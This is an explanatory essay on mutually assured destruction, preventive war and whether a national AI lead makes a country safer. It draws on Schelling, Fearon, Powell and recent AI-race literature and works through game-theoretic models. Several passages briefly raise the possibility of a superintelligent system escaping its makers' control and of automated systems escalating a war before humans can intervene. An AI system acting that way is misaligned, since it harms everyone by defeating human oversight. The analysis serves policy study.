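# Mutually assured destruction and whether a national AI lead makes a country safer

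## Mutually assured destruction and what escaping it would mean

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia are still in it. Many strategists think it is one reason nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with one another, because a government has little to gain from destroying another country's cities if it expects to lose its own.

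Advances in artificial intelligence have led some writers to ask whether this condition will last. An AI lead is the margin, in capability or time, by which one country's most advanced AI exceeds its rival's. With a large enough lead, a country might learn to destroy or block its rival's nuclear forces, and would then have much less to fear from them. The rival, still nuclear-armed, might see this coming and act before it happened. The value of a lead to the country that holds it (the leader) therefore depends heavily on how nuclear deterrence works and what escaping it would take.

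### How retaliation survives a surprise attack

MAD requires each side to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and a large arsenal does not guarantee that. In the late 1950s the United States kept almost all of its nuclear striking power on some 42 above-ground bomber bases. A single hydrogen bomb on each might have all but eliminated it, as the journalist Stewart Alsop recalled in a *Saturday Evening Post* article that the CIA (1962) filed with an internal memorandum. The United States could have devastated the Soviet Union by attacking first, but it could not be sure of doing so after a Soviet surprise attack. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, made that ability to retaliate the official test. His *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967) defined "assured destruction" as a reliable ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise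 attack. A second strike is retaliation with forces that survived an attack, and it is secure when the attacker cannot count on preventing it.

Nuclear powers protect these forces by hiding them in submarines, moving them around on land or burying them in silos. In 1967, by McNamara's count, the United States had 41 missile submarines with 656 launchers, most of them under the sea at any given moment. Mobile launchers travel by road or rail, often enough that an attacker's information about their positions becomes outdated. Silos cannot move, and the enemy usually knows where they are, so they depend on depth and concrete. Alsop reported that a warhead exploding several miles away could wreck one of the early above-ground missiles, while destroying a buried one took a direct hit or a very near miss. The Pentagon's rule of thumb was that the Soviet Union would need eight missiles to destroy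 each hardened American one. The United States expected to have more than 800 hardened missiles by the end of 1964, so destroying them all would have taken about 6,400. American intelligence at the time estimated that the Soviet Union had about 100 long-range missiles.

Having more missiles also makes a country's ability to retaliate harder to destroy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980), an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400, because each further halving of the survivors takes one more missile aimed at every original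 target. (In general, an attacker facing $N$ missiles needs about $N \log_2(N/100)$.) Schelling assumed that the attacker fires everything at once and cannot see which targets it has missed, and he thought the model too specialised to make a strong case for arms races. The model also assumes one warhead per missile. Once engineers could fit several warheads on a missile, an attacker could aim a single missile at several silos.

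A country can also save its forces by launching them before the enemy's warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning. Bombers allow a milder version of this because they can turn back if the warning was wrong. In 1962 half of America's 1,500 strategic bombers stood on 15-minute alert, ready to take off when radar showed incoming missiles. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled after launch. Schelling disliked the idea of answering an ambiguous warning with an attack, because the country would have started a nuclear war if the alarm was false and given up its last chance to talk the enemy out of attacking if it was true.

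Finally, somebody has to be alive and able to give the order. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet-era system, for this purpose. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, it is semi-automated and passes launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership.

### Why probable retaliation is enough

McNamara wanted an aggressor to face the certainty of suicide. Deterrence can work with much less than certainty, because the attacker has to decide before it knows how the attack will turn out. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking them all is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, and an American missile submarine of 1967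 carried 16 missiles on average. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, the chance that at least one survives is roughly one in ten.

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. If one new detection method revealed all ten positions at once, the attacker's chance of complete success could climb towards 95 per cent. But the political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, points out that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The attacker would be relying on an estimate of its chances that it had no good way to check.

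McNamara set a high standard for how much damage the surviving forces must be able to do. He reckoned that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons of at least about that size, so more than four-fifths of them could fail to arrive and the rest would still meet his standard.

North Korea's case suggests that the real bar is far lower. In most earlier wars, an army had to win before it could do its worst to the enemy's population. As Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), nuclear weapons let a country do enormous harm to an enemy's people while the enemy's army is still undefeated. Fearon makes the same point about North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy compared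 with any of theirs. Before 1945, such a state would have been close to helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon considers nuclear-armed North Korea quite secure against invasion, and he sees no sign that having thousands more warheads has helped America coerce the Kim regime.

The example is imperfect because Seoul lies within reach of North Korea's conventional weapons, as Fearon acknowledges, and the regime had already lasted five decades after the Korean War before its first nuclear test in 2006. It is also not MAD in the strict sense, because North Korea could not destroy the United States as a society. But if the risk of losing a few cities is enough to deter the United States, a country hoping to escape a rival's deterrent would have to stop nearly all of the rival's weapons, not just most.

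None of this rules out war between nuclear powers. Fearon compares their crises to auctions, and earlier great-power conflicts to wrestling matches. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the side with the better army. A country losing a conventional war therefore has something to bargain with as long as its nuclear forces survive.

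### Why a rival's secure forces can be good news

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Schelling illustrated its absence with two gunfighters in a Western. Either can kill the other, but only the slower one dies, so each has a reason to draw early and knows that the other does too. A shoot-out could therefore begin with both men acting in self-defence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling had already asked whether such fears could compound until they trapped two rational players who both understood their predicament.

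If both gunfighters were sure of living long enough to fire back with a steady hand, neither would gain anything by drawing first. Schelling concluded from this that the United States should be glad if it could not find Soviet missile submarines, a view many people found odd. If the Soviet government were confident that its forces would survive an attack, it would have less reason to strike early or react to every false alarm, so Americans would be safer. The US Navy was then working urgently on submarine detection. Schelling thought it had to continue, if only to learn what the Soviets might discover, while hoping that the problem had no solution.

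The same reasoning changes which weapons look threatening. A missile that can hit only cities gives its owner no reason to fire first. Counterforce weapons, which can find and destroy the enemy's missiles, are most useful before the enemy has launched, so their owner is tempted to strike early, and the enemy has reason to fear that it might. Schelling likened a stable balance of terror to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each side's population held to guarantee its good behaviour. On that view, a defence that protected a country's cities would remove the guarantee.

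Schelling added that an enemy's invulnerable forces are good news only for a country that does not intend to strike first or is politically unable to. A government that wanted to keep the option of threatening a first strike would see those forces as an obstacle and would value technology that might remove them. Much of the disagreement about an AI lead depends on which kind of government the leader has, and which kind its rival believes it has.

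### Attacking now or fighting later

A preemptive attacker believes the other side is about to attack and wants to strike first. A preventive attacker expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now, even if no enemy attack is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which opened the Six-Day War, as the standard case of preemption, and Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq as a classic case of prevention. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence, but usually not prevention. Many attacks fall between the two. RAND expects a government to weigh how certain the threat is against how much it would gain by going first. The political damage from attacking first can outweigh a real military advantage, as when Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt in October 1973.

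Crisis stability mainly protects against preemption. A country whose second strike is secure today has little reason to rush in a crisis, but it may still see reason to attack if it expects to lose its second strike in three years. An AI lead could therefore create a motive for preventive attack well before the leader had any weapon it could use.

### Two routes out of MAD

Escape from MAD, or nuclear primacy, means gaining the ability to attack or coerce a nuclear rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Fearon identifies two ways to gain it. One is a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. The attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time. It might instead use a cyberattack to cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons. Fearon expects the effects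 to wear off, so the attacker would still have to physically destroy the weapons or bring down the government before communications returned.

The other route is a near-perfect defence. Each warhead can destroy much of a city, and a shield that stops 95 per cent of 200 incoming warheads still lets ten through. The defence would also have to stop weapons other than missiles. Fearon mentions bombs smuggled into the country in advance, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that Russia has been developing, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

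Fearon treats these routes as alternatives, but a country could combine them. If a rival has 300 warheads, a strike that destroys 90 per cent of them leaves 30, and a defence that stops 90 per cent of those leaves three. Either measure alone would leave 30. Even three may be too many, judging by North Korea. The combined effect is one reason a rival might find even a leaky shield alarming when the country building it is also getting better at finding submarines and mobile launchers. Sources disagree about whether AI could make either route work. Fearon thinks both unlikely, while the Modern War Institute essay allows that advanced AI could expose forces that now survive by hiding, but expects it to improve the hiding as well.

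### Two kinds of AI superiority

Some military advantages from AI would not bring a country closer to escaping mutually assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that might come from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. Examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, next-generation drones, and devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A "strategic monopoly" would end the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leading state's will. It might come from sensors that reveal every submarine, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, or a missile defence that removes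 the enemy's ability to strike back.

If Fearon is right about auctions, there is a limit to what a country can gain from subnuclear dominance. A leader with vastly better drones and cyberweapons could take marginal territory or win a regional war, but a nuclear-armed rival could still respond to a threat to its survival by raising the risk of nuclear war. A strategic monopoly would take away that option. But the same research may contribute to both kinds of advantage, since software that tracks ships and trucks for a conventional campaign is also a start on tracking missile submarines and mobile launchers.

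Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which suggests why a government might want to be that state. They also warn that merely pursuing such power could tempt rivals into preventive action. Their own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on states threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. This leaves open whether a lead that could grow into a strategic monopoly would protect the country that holds it or endanger it.

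## The opposing claims about an AI lead

Many supporters and many critics of a US race for superintelligence think the first country to build it might overpower even a nuclear-armed state. The supporters conclude that the United States must be that country. The critics reply that a rival with the same belief would try to stop the United States, possibly by force.

### The case that a lead protects

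Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided weapons, sensors and better aircraft. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress.

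Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows only what such a lead does to a conventional army. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would work against a nuclear power too. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones might slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles, as a sign of what missile defence can already do. Even that rate might not be enough against nuclear warheads. He thinks even a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough.

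One reason supporters give for wanting a national AI lead is that strength deters adversaries. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a strategy of threatening autocracies with military superiority and offering them a share of AI's benefits if they stop competing. The democracies would then use AI to defeat censorship in those countries and help democratise them. Amodei has since qualified his position. In a later essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he asks democracies to use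 AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In September 2026 he also called for AI companies to pace their progress.

Another reason to seek a lead is to keep superintelligence from a rival. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator who had it could impose his will abroad and, with perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police, never again have to worry about a coup or an uprising. He thinks China could compete by stealing American algorithms and building more power plants and data centres than the United States can. In the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Keeping superintelligence from a rival would not require an American lead if nobody built it, but Aschenbrenner expects any agreement not to build it to collapse, because each side would be too tempted to race ahead and too afraid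 that the other would.

Aschenbrenner also wants a margin of time for safety. Researchers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or divert much of their computing power to making sure they can control the system. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop. He hopes the United States would then use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, much as it offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons.

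The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted part of this thinking in November 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across cognitive tasks. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet influenced military or industrial policy much. Most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

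Official language has since become more competitive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and its promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race. It also quotes President Trump's claims that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. None of these statements mentions overcoming a nuclear deterrent. The administration also hasn't consistently tried to deny AI to China. It has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, and its 2025 action plan endorsed open-weight models, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. Anyone, including China's military, can download and run such models.

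### The trap in racing

Katzke and Futerman grant the supporters' assumptions and ask what follows from them, without taking a position on whether superintelligence would be decisive. The physicist Max Tegmark takes a similar approach in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, where he claims that Amodei's strategy harms American national security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence makes sense only if it would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and it would have to undermine rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The case for racing also assumes that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

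If the Chinese and Russian governments understand what superintelligence could do, they will see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, and they may attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeds. They could use cyberweapons, conventional missiles, or possibly even tactical nuclear weapons. They might expect the attack to stay limited, since the United States would also want to avoid an all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game as evidence, in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players in a war game don't face the destruction a real war would bring.

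They see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing for it, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
- It might hide its progress. A project of this size would probably give itself away through its energy use, construction, supply chains and the activities of its researchers.
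- China might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself. That would require a very close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety.

The first of these is less contradictory than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Aschenbrenner does not think China is making an all-out effort yet. He expects it to start once it sees how fast AI is improving, so he can consistently want the United States to get as far ahead as possible before then. But he expects soaring AI revenues, the early automation of software engineering and trillion-dollar computing clusters to alert Beijing, and all of these would probably appear before superintelligence, giving China some time to react.

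The close race is a bigger problem for him. A two-year lead would give the United States time for safety work, but China would also conclude that it probably could not catch up by waiting. So the lead that is best for safety may also be the most likely to provoke an attack.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, the lead shrinks and the United States has helped to pay for its rival's programme. If American security prevents theft, China loses a peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Tight security would also tend to concentrate the project in a few places, which would make it easier to bomb. But Katzke and Futerman leave out a third option, which is that China could build more nuclear weapons or hide them better. Its leaders might find that much safer than attacking an American data centre.

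The leading country would also face dangers at home. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden leap in ability would leave them little time to develop controls. Even if they kept control, the company or officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a concentration of power.

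### Would both sides rather hold back?

Supporters of racing could accept all these dangers and still think a race is inevitable because the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0.

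Let $p$ be the probability that the other side holds back. On average, holding back is worth $10p$ and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Holding back is better whenever $p$ exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these payoffs, the two countries would not need a very reliable way of checking on each other.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone. If that were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because a country that races alone may still provoke a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's hopes for an American victory might set it above 10. Much of the dispute over racing is about this value, which nobody has a good way to measure.

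Their other example shows how a government could race while aware of the danger. Suppose the government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement that brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

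### Corner-cutting, war and loss of control

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments calculate well. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worries more about haste, and his chapter in Kreps and colleagues starts with AI companies. In 2025, outside experts typically had a few days or weeks to test a leading company's new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage expects the same competitive pressure to affect governments as they adopt AI for national security.

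Brundage thinks a government might strike on incomplete information if it believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. (He calls this preemptive war, but the usual term is preventive war.) The Cold War balance became fairly stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, whereas AI might change the balance within weeks or months. Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene. That could happen even if neither side was trying to escape mutual vulnerability.

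Kreps disagrees with him about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close the others are to AGI, so faster progress might be safer if rivals could observe it. Her argument supports a fast, fairly open race but gives little support to a country that hopes to pull ahead in secret.

Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken as one of three dangers in racing. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because they see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor public signs that Beijing is trying to get there first. If they are right, the fear of a Chinese victory is a poor reason to race, and an American race might persuade China to join in. However, a programme that China was hiding successfully would also produce few public signs.

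Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman in their claims about the danger of war. They argue that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Attacking a rival's AI programme might not stop it, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think such an attack could happen, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider it most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

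Rendall and colleagues think losing control of superintelligence could be the worst danger, since it could kill everyone, including people in the country that won the race. Building AI is faster without regard for safety, so a race favours whoever is least careful. Aschenbrenner argued that a leader with time to spare could use it to be careful. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government has to want to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They also doubt his plan for enforcing safety rules abroad. China would first have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

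### The argument in five premises

The claim that a lead provokes attack rests on five premises:

1. The lead threatens to let the leader escape from mutually assured destruction.
2. The rival believes this.
3. The rival prefers acting to waiting.
4. The rival can act effectively.
5. The leader cannot reassure the rival that it won't exploit the lead.

If all five premises are true, the rival will probably resort to sabotage, or to war if sabotage is not enough. The argument matters even if the premises are uncertain. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

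Aschenbrenner accepts the premise that AI could let a country escape mutually assured destruction. The strongest fear of Chinese superintelligence also depends on this premise, because the American nuclear arsenal would otherwise still deter China from threatening the United States' survival. The Trump administration's statements are consistent with wanting only a general technological advantage. People who hold that position can reject the premise, but they then have to give up the claim that coming second would be intolerable. Fearon rejects the premise for both countries because he doubts that any country's AI could defeat a secure second strike.

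The strategist Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that a rival could believe it was about to lose its deterrent even if Fearon is right. Supporters of racing can argue that Beijing does not yet take superintelligence seriously, but this will become harder to argue if AI keeps improving. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives about a 70 per cent chance that the first premise of its version of the argument will hold, largely because it expects China's awareness of AI to grow greatly in the coming years.

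A supporter of racing can accept both premises above and still expect the rival to wait. Attacking a nuclear-armed country risks immediate destruction, while living under its dominance might mean a serious loss of power and independence without mass death. A government that cares most about survival could reasonably choose to wait, so Katzke and Futerman's assumption about what states want does not settle whether the rival would attack.

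Much depends on what the rival's leaders expect to happen to them, and some supporters of racing weaken their own case on this point. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei hoped for what he called an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders who took that phrase and the plan to defeat their censorship seriously might expect to lose power even if China itself came to no harm.

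**The ability to act.** Supporters can also deny, without contradicting themselves, that an attack would work. The leader might spread out its data centres or protect them well, and an attack might only delay it. But Aschenbrenner, who is a supporter, wrote in 2024 that it was trivially easy for China to infiltrate American AI companies. Spies who can steal a model may also be able to damage one, so he can consistently deny that an attack would work only if the companies adopt the much stricter security he recommends.

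The leading country could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use its advantage, or by offering to share the benefits of AI, as Amodei suggested. Aschenbrenner would find it hard to rely on such a promise. He rejects arms control because he thinks the decisive advantage would tempt any country to break its word. A Chinese official could say the same about an American promise of restraint. Aschenbrenner might answer that democracies are more trustworthy, but the promise would work only if Beijing believed that too.

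## Why a threatened escape could lead to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to settle for something close to the expected result and avoid those losses. Suppose they are dividing territory and influence worth 10 in total. In a war, each would have an even chance of winning all of it but would lose 1 in the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 4 to each side ($0.5 \times 10 - 1$), so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 4. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, concluded that a government's hope of gaining from a war is not enough to explain it. The explanation also has to show what kept the two sides from a bargain that both would have preferred.

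He found two main obstacles. To get better terms, governments hide or exaggerate their strength and determination, so they may misjudge each other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that both obstacles, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one country develops superintelligence. The country falling behind might attack before it grew weaker. Either side might strike first in a crisis, and a leading country with some protection against retaliation might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

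### Fighting to avoid a worse peace

In Fearon's account, a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded. Similarly, China might expect to have to give way to a dominant United States over Taiwan, trade, or even its form of government, even if it did not expect a nuclear attack.

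The leader has good reason to head off an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it might offer the rival generous terms. But both sides know it could withdraw them once it was stronger. This problem can arise even if neither side is especially greedy or misunderstands the other. Fearon sees the same problem in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been worth little because Austria would later have had little choice but to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

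A simplified version of his model shows when the motive is strong enough. Two states divide a good worth 1 a year. They value next year's benefits at $\delta$ times this year's, so holding the whole good forever is worth $1/(1-\delta)$. The rival would win a war with probability $q$ this year and a lower probability $q'$ from next year on. The winner keeps everything, and the war costs the rival $d$. Attacking now is therefore worth

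$$\frac{q}{1-\delta} - d.$$

To find the most that the rival could get from peace, start with next year. The leader will then offer just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is $q'/(1-\delta) - d$, or nothing if that number is negative. This year, the most it can do is hand over the whole good. Peace is therefore worth at most

$$1 + \delta \max\left(0,\ \frac{q'}{1-\delta} - d\right).$$

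Suppose $\delta = 0.9$ and the rival's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 by next year. These numbers and those below are illustrative, not estimates of any real country's interests. If the harm from war is 1, attacking now is worth 4 to the rival. Fighting next year would be worth nothing, so peace is worth at most 1, and the rival attacks even if the leader offers it everything for the first year. If the war is nuclear and the harm is 50, attacking is worth −45 and peace is still worth up to 1, so the rival gives in.

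Fearon's published condition has no floor at zero, so it lets the leader take more from the rival than the whole good they are dividing. With the same numbers, the rival would attack at any cost of war below 31, rather than only below 4 as in the version above. Taking more than the whole good makes little sense in a border dispute, but it may be realistic for domination, since a country that had escaped MAD could overthrow the rival's government as well as take territory.

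Suppose the rival counts domination as an additional loss, starting next year. It would choose nuclear war only if that loss exceeded about 51, because $1 - 0.9 \times 51$ is roughly −45, so it would have to consider domination slightly worse than nuclear war. This assumes that a war now would prevent domination whoever won, perhaps by wrecking the leader's AI programme, and that a war next year would come too late. If losing the war also led to domination, the loss from domination would have to exceed about 102.

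### How fast the balance shifts

How fast the rival's chance of winning a war falls matters as much as how far it falls. Suppose war costs 1 and the rival's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% over eight years, or five percentage points a year. The rival never attacks, because each year the leader can give it enough of that year's good to make up for that year's decline. If the whole fall happens in a single year, the leader cannot offer enough to prevent an attack.

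Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting. In his version, war destroys a fraction of the disputed good instead of imposing a fixed loss. For very patient states, a sudden fall of 0.4 in the rival's chance of winning leads to war only if the war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the good. If it would destroy more than half, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not lead to war. A deliberate nuclear attack is therefore hard to explain as a response to a shift in power alone, although a limited conventional war is not.

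Powell also considers leaders who care about their own position. They may start a war that is bad for their country if winning it would do more to keep them in power than a settlement would. Chinese leaders who expected to lose power under American dominance might therefore see that dominance as a much greater loss than ordinary Chinese people would. But an all-out nuclear war would probably destroy the leaders too, so this motive better explains a limited attack.

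A rival could also try to keep its deterrent by building more weapons and hiding them better. Powell points out that the expense of deterring an enemy year after year can itself become a reason for war. He quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some kind of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. An AI lead might put a rival in a similar position if every improvement in American submarine detection forced it to pay for more protection. But war would be a far worse option for the rival than it was for Eisenhower, because the United States now has a large and secure nuclear arsenal.

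### Sabotage and the risk of escalation

The rival has choices between nuclear war and giving in. Suppose it can sabotage the leader's AI programme at a cost of 1. The sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of preserving the rival's present position, which is worth 5 (an even chance at a good worth 10). There is also some probability $e$ that it leads to nuclear war, which is worth −45. Otherwise it changes nothing, and the rival is left with $W$, the value of not acting. Sabotage is worth

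$$-1 + 0.3 \times 5 - 45e + (0.7 - e)W,$$

which is better than not acting as long as

$$e < \frac{0.5 - 0.3W}{45 + W}.$$

If domination only means losing the good, $W$ is 1, and the rival will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 0.4 per cent. If domination adds a loss of 20, $W$ falls to −17, and the rival will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent, even though a loss of 20 is much too small to make deliberate nuclear war worthwhile in this example.

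A rival's decision also depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. If domination adds no loss, sabotage needs at least a 25 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting, even with no risk of escalation. With the added loss of 20, about 5 per cent is enough. A leader can therefore deter a mildly worried rival by making its own AI programme hard to damage, but that may not stop a rival that expects to lose nearly all its independence.

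The example supports Katzke and Futerman's view that a rival might choose a limited attack, since a government that would never accept a 20 per cent risk might well accept one of 0.2 per cent. But it makes the decision look too easy, because no government could measure such a risk. A rival that believed it was running a 0.4 per cent risk might easily be running one of 4 per cent. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved and irregular slope, on which neither the climber nor the onlookers can tell exactly how likely he is to slip. The leader's response might depend on which officials were in the room, or on whether a particular study was finished.

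### Striking first in a crisis

A crisis can lead to war even if neither side wanted to stop the other from becoming stronger. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if the enemy struck first and no damage if neither side attacked. If it struck first itself, it would suffer 80 units, because the enemy could still retaliate with most of its forces. The country should then strike only if it thinks the chance of an imminent enemy attack is above 80 per cent. If better weapons cut the damage it would suffer after striking first to 20 units, it should strike once it puts that chance above 20 per cent.

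This is why partial progress towards a disarming strike could be dangerous in a confrontation over, say, Taiwan. China would know that the United States needed less evidence than before to justify an attack, so it might put its forces on alert. Americans might take the alert as evidence that China was about to strike. Schelling studied this reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which a small danger might grow into a large one.

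Fearon doubts that it often works this way. He grants that two gunslingers may be unable to keep the peace if each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever trusts wrongly may be killed. But in Schelling's case neither side wants to attack unless it thinks the other will, and Fearon expects that two governments could resolve that by talking. He also cites an earlier argument by Powell that Schelling's spiral cannot arise between rational adversaries. In Fearon's own model, the advantage of going first rules out peace only when it raises a side's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs of war, as a share of what is at stake. If those costs exceed the whole stake, no first-strike advantage is large enough. An advantage that only lowers the attacker's costs narrows the range of acceptable bargains but doesn't eliminate it.

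Powell shows that the two kinds of attack are closely related. A country that keeps talking gives its enemy the chance to strike first, so waiting has the same effect as a sudden loss of power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise describe the situation as equivalent to the one that leads to preventive war. The shift in power can happen within a single crisis, without years of technological progress.

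Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first mostly makes other causes of war worse. European leaders held extreme views about this advantage in 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until July. They began to worry about it only late in the crisis, and they also saw political disadvantages in attacking first. The advantage left less room for agreement, so a few threatening moves were enough to commit both sides to war.

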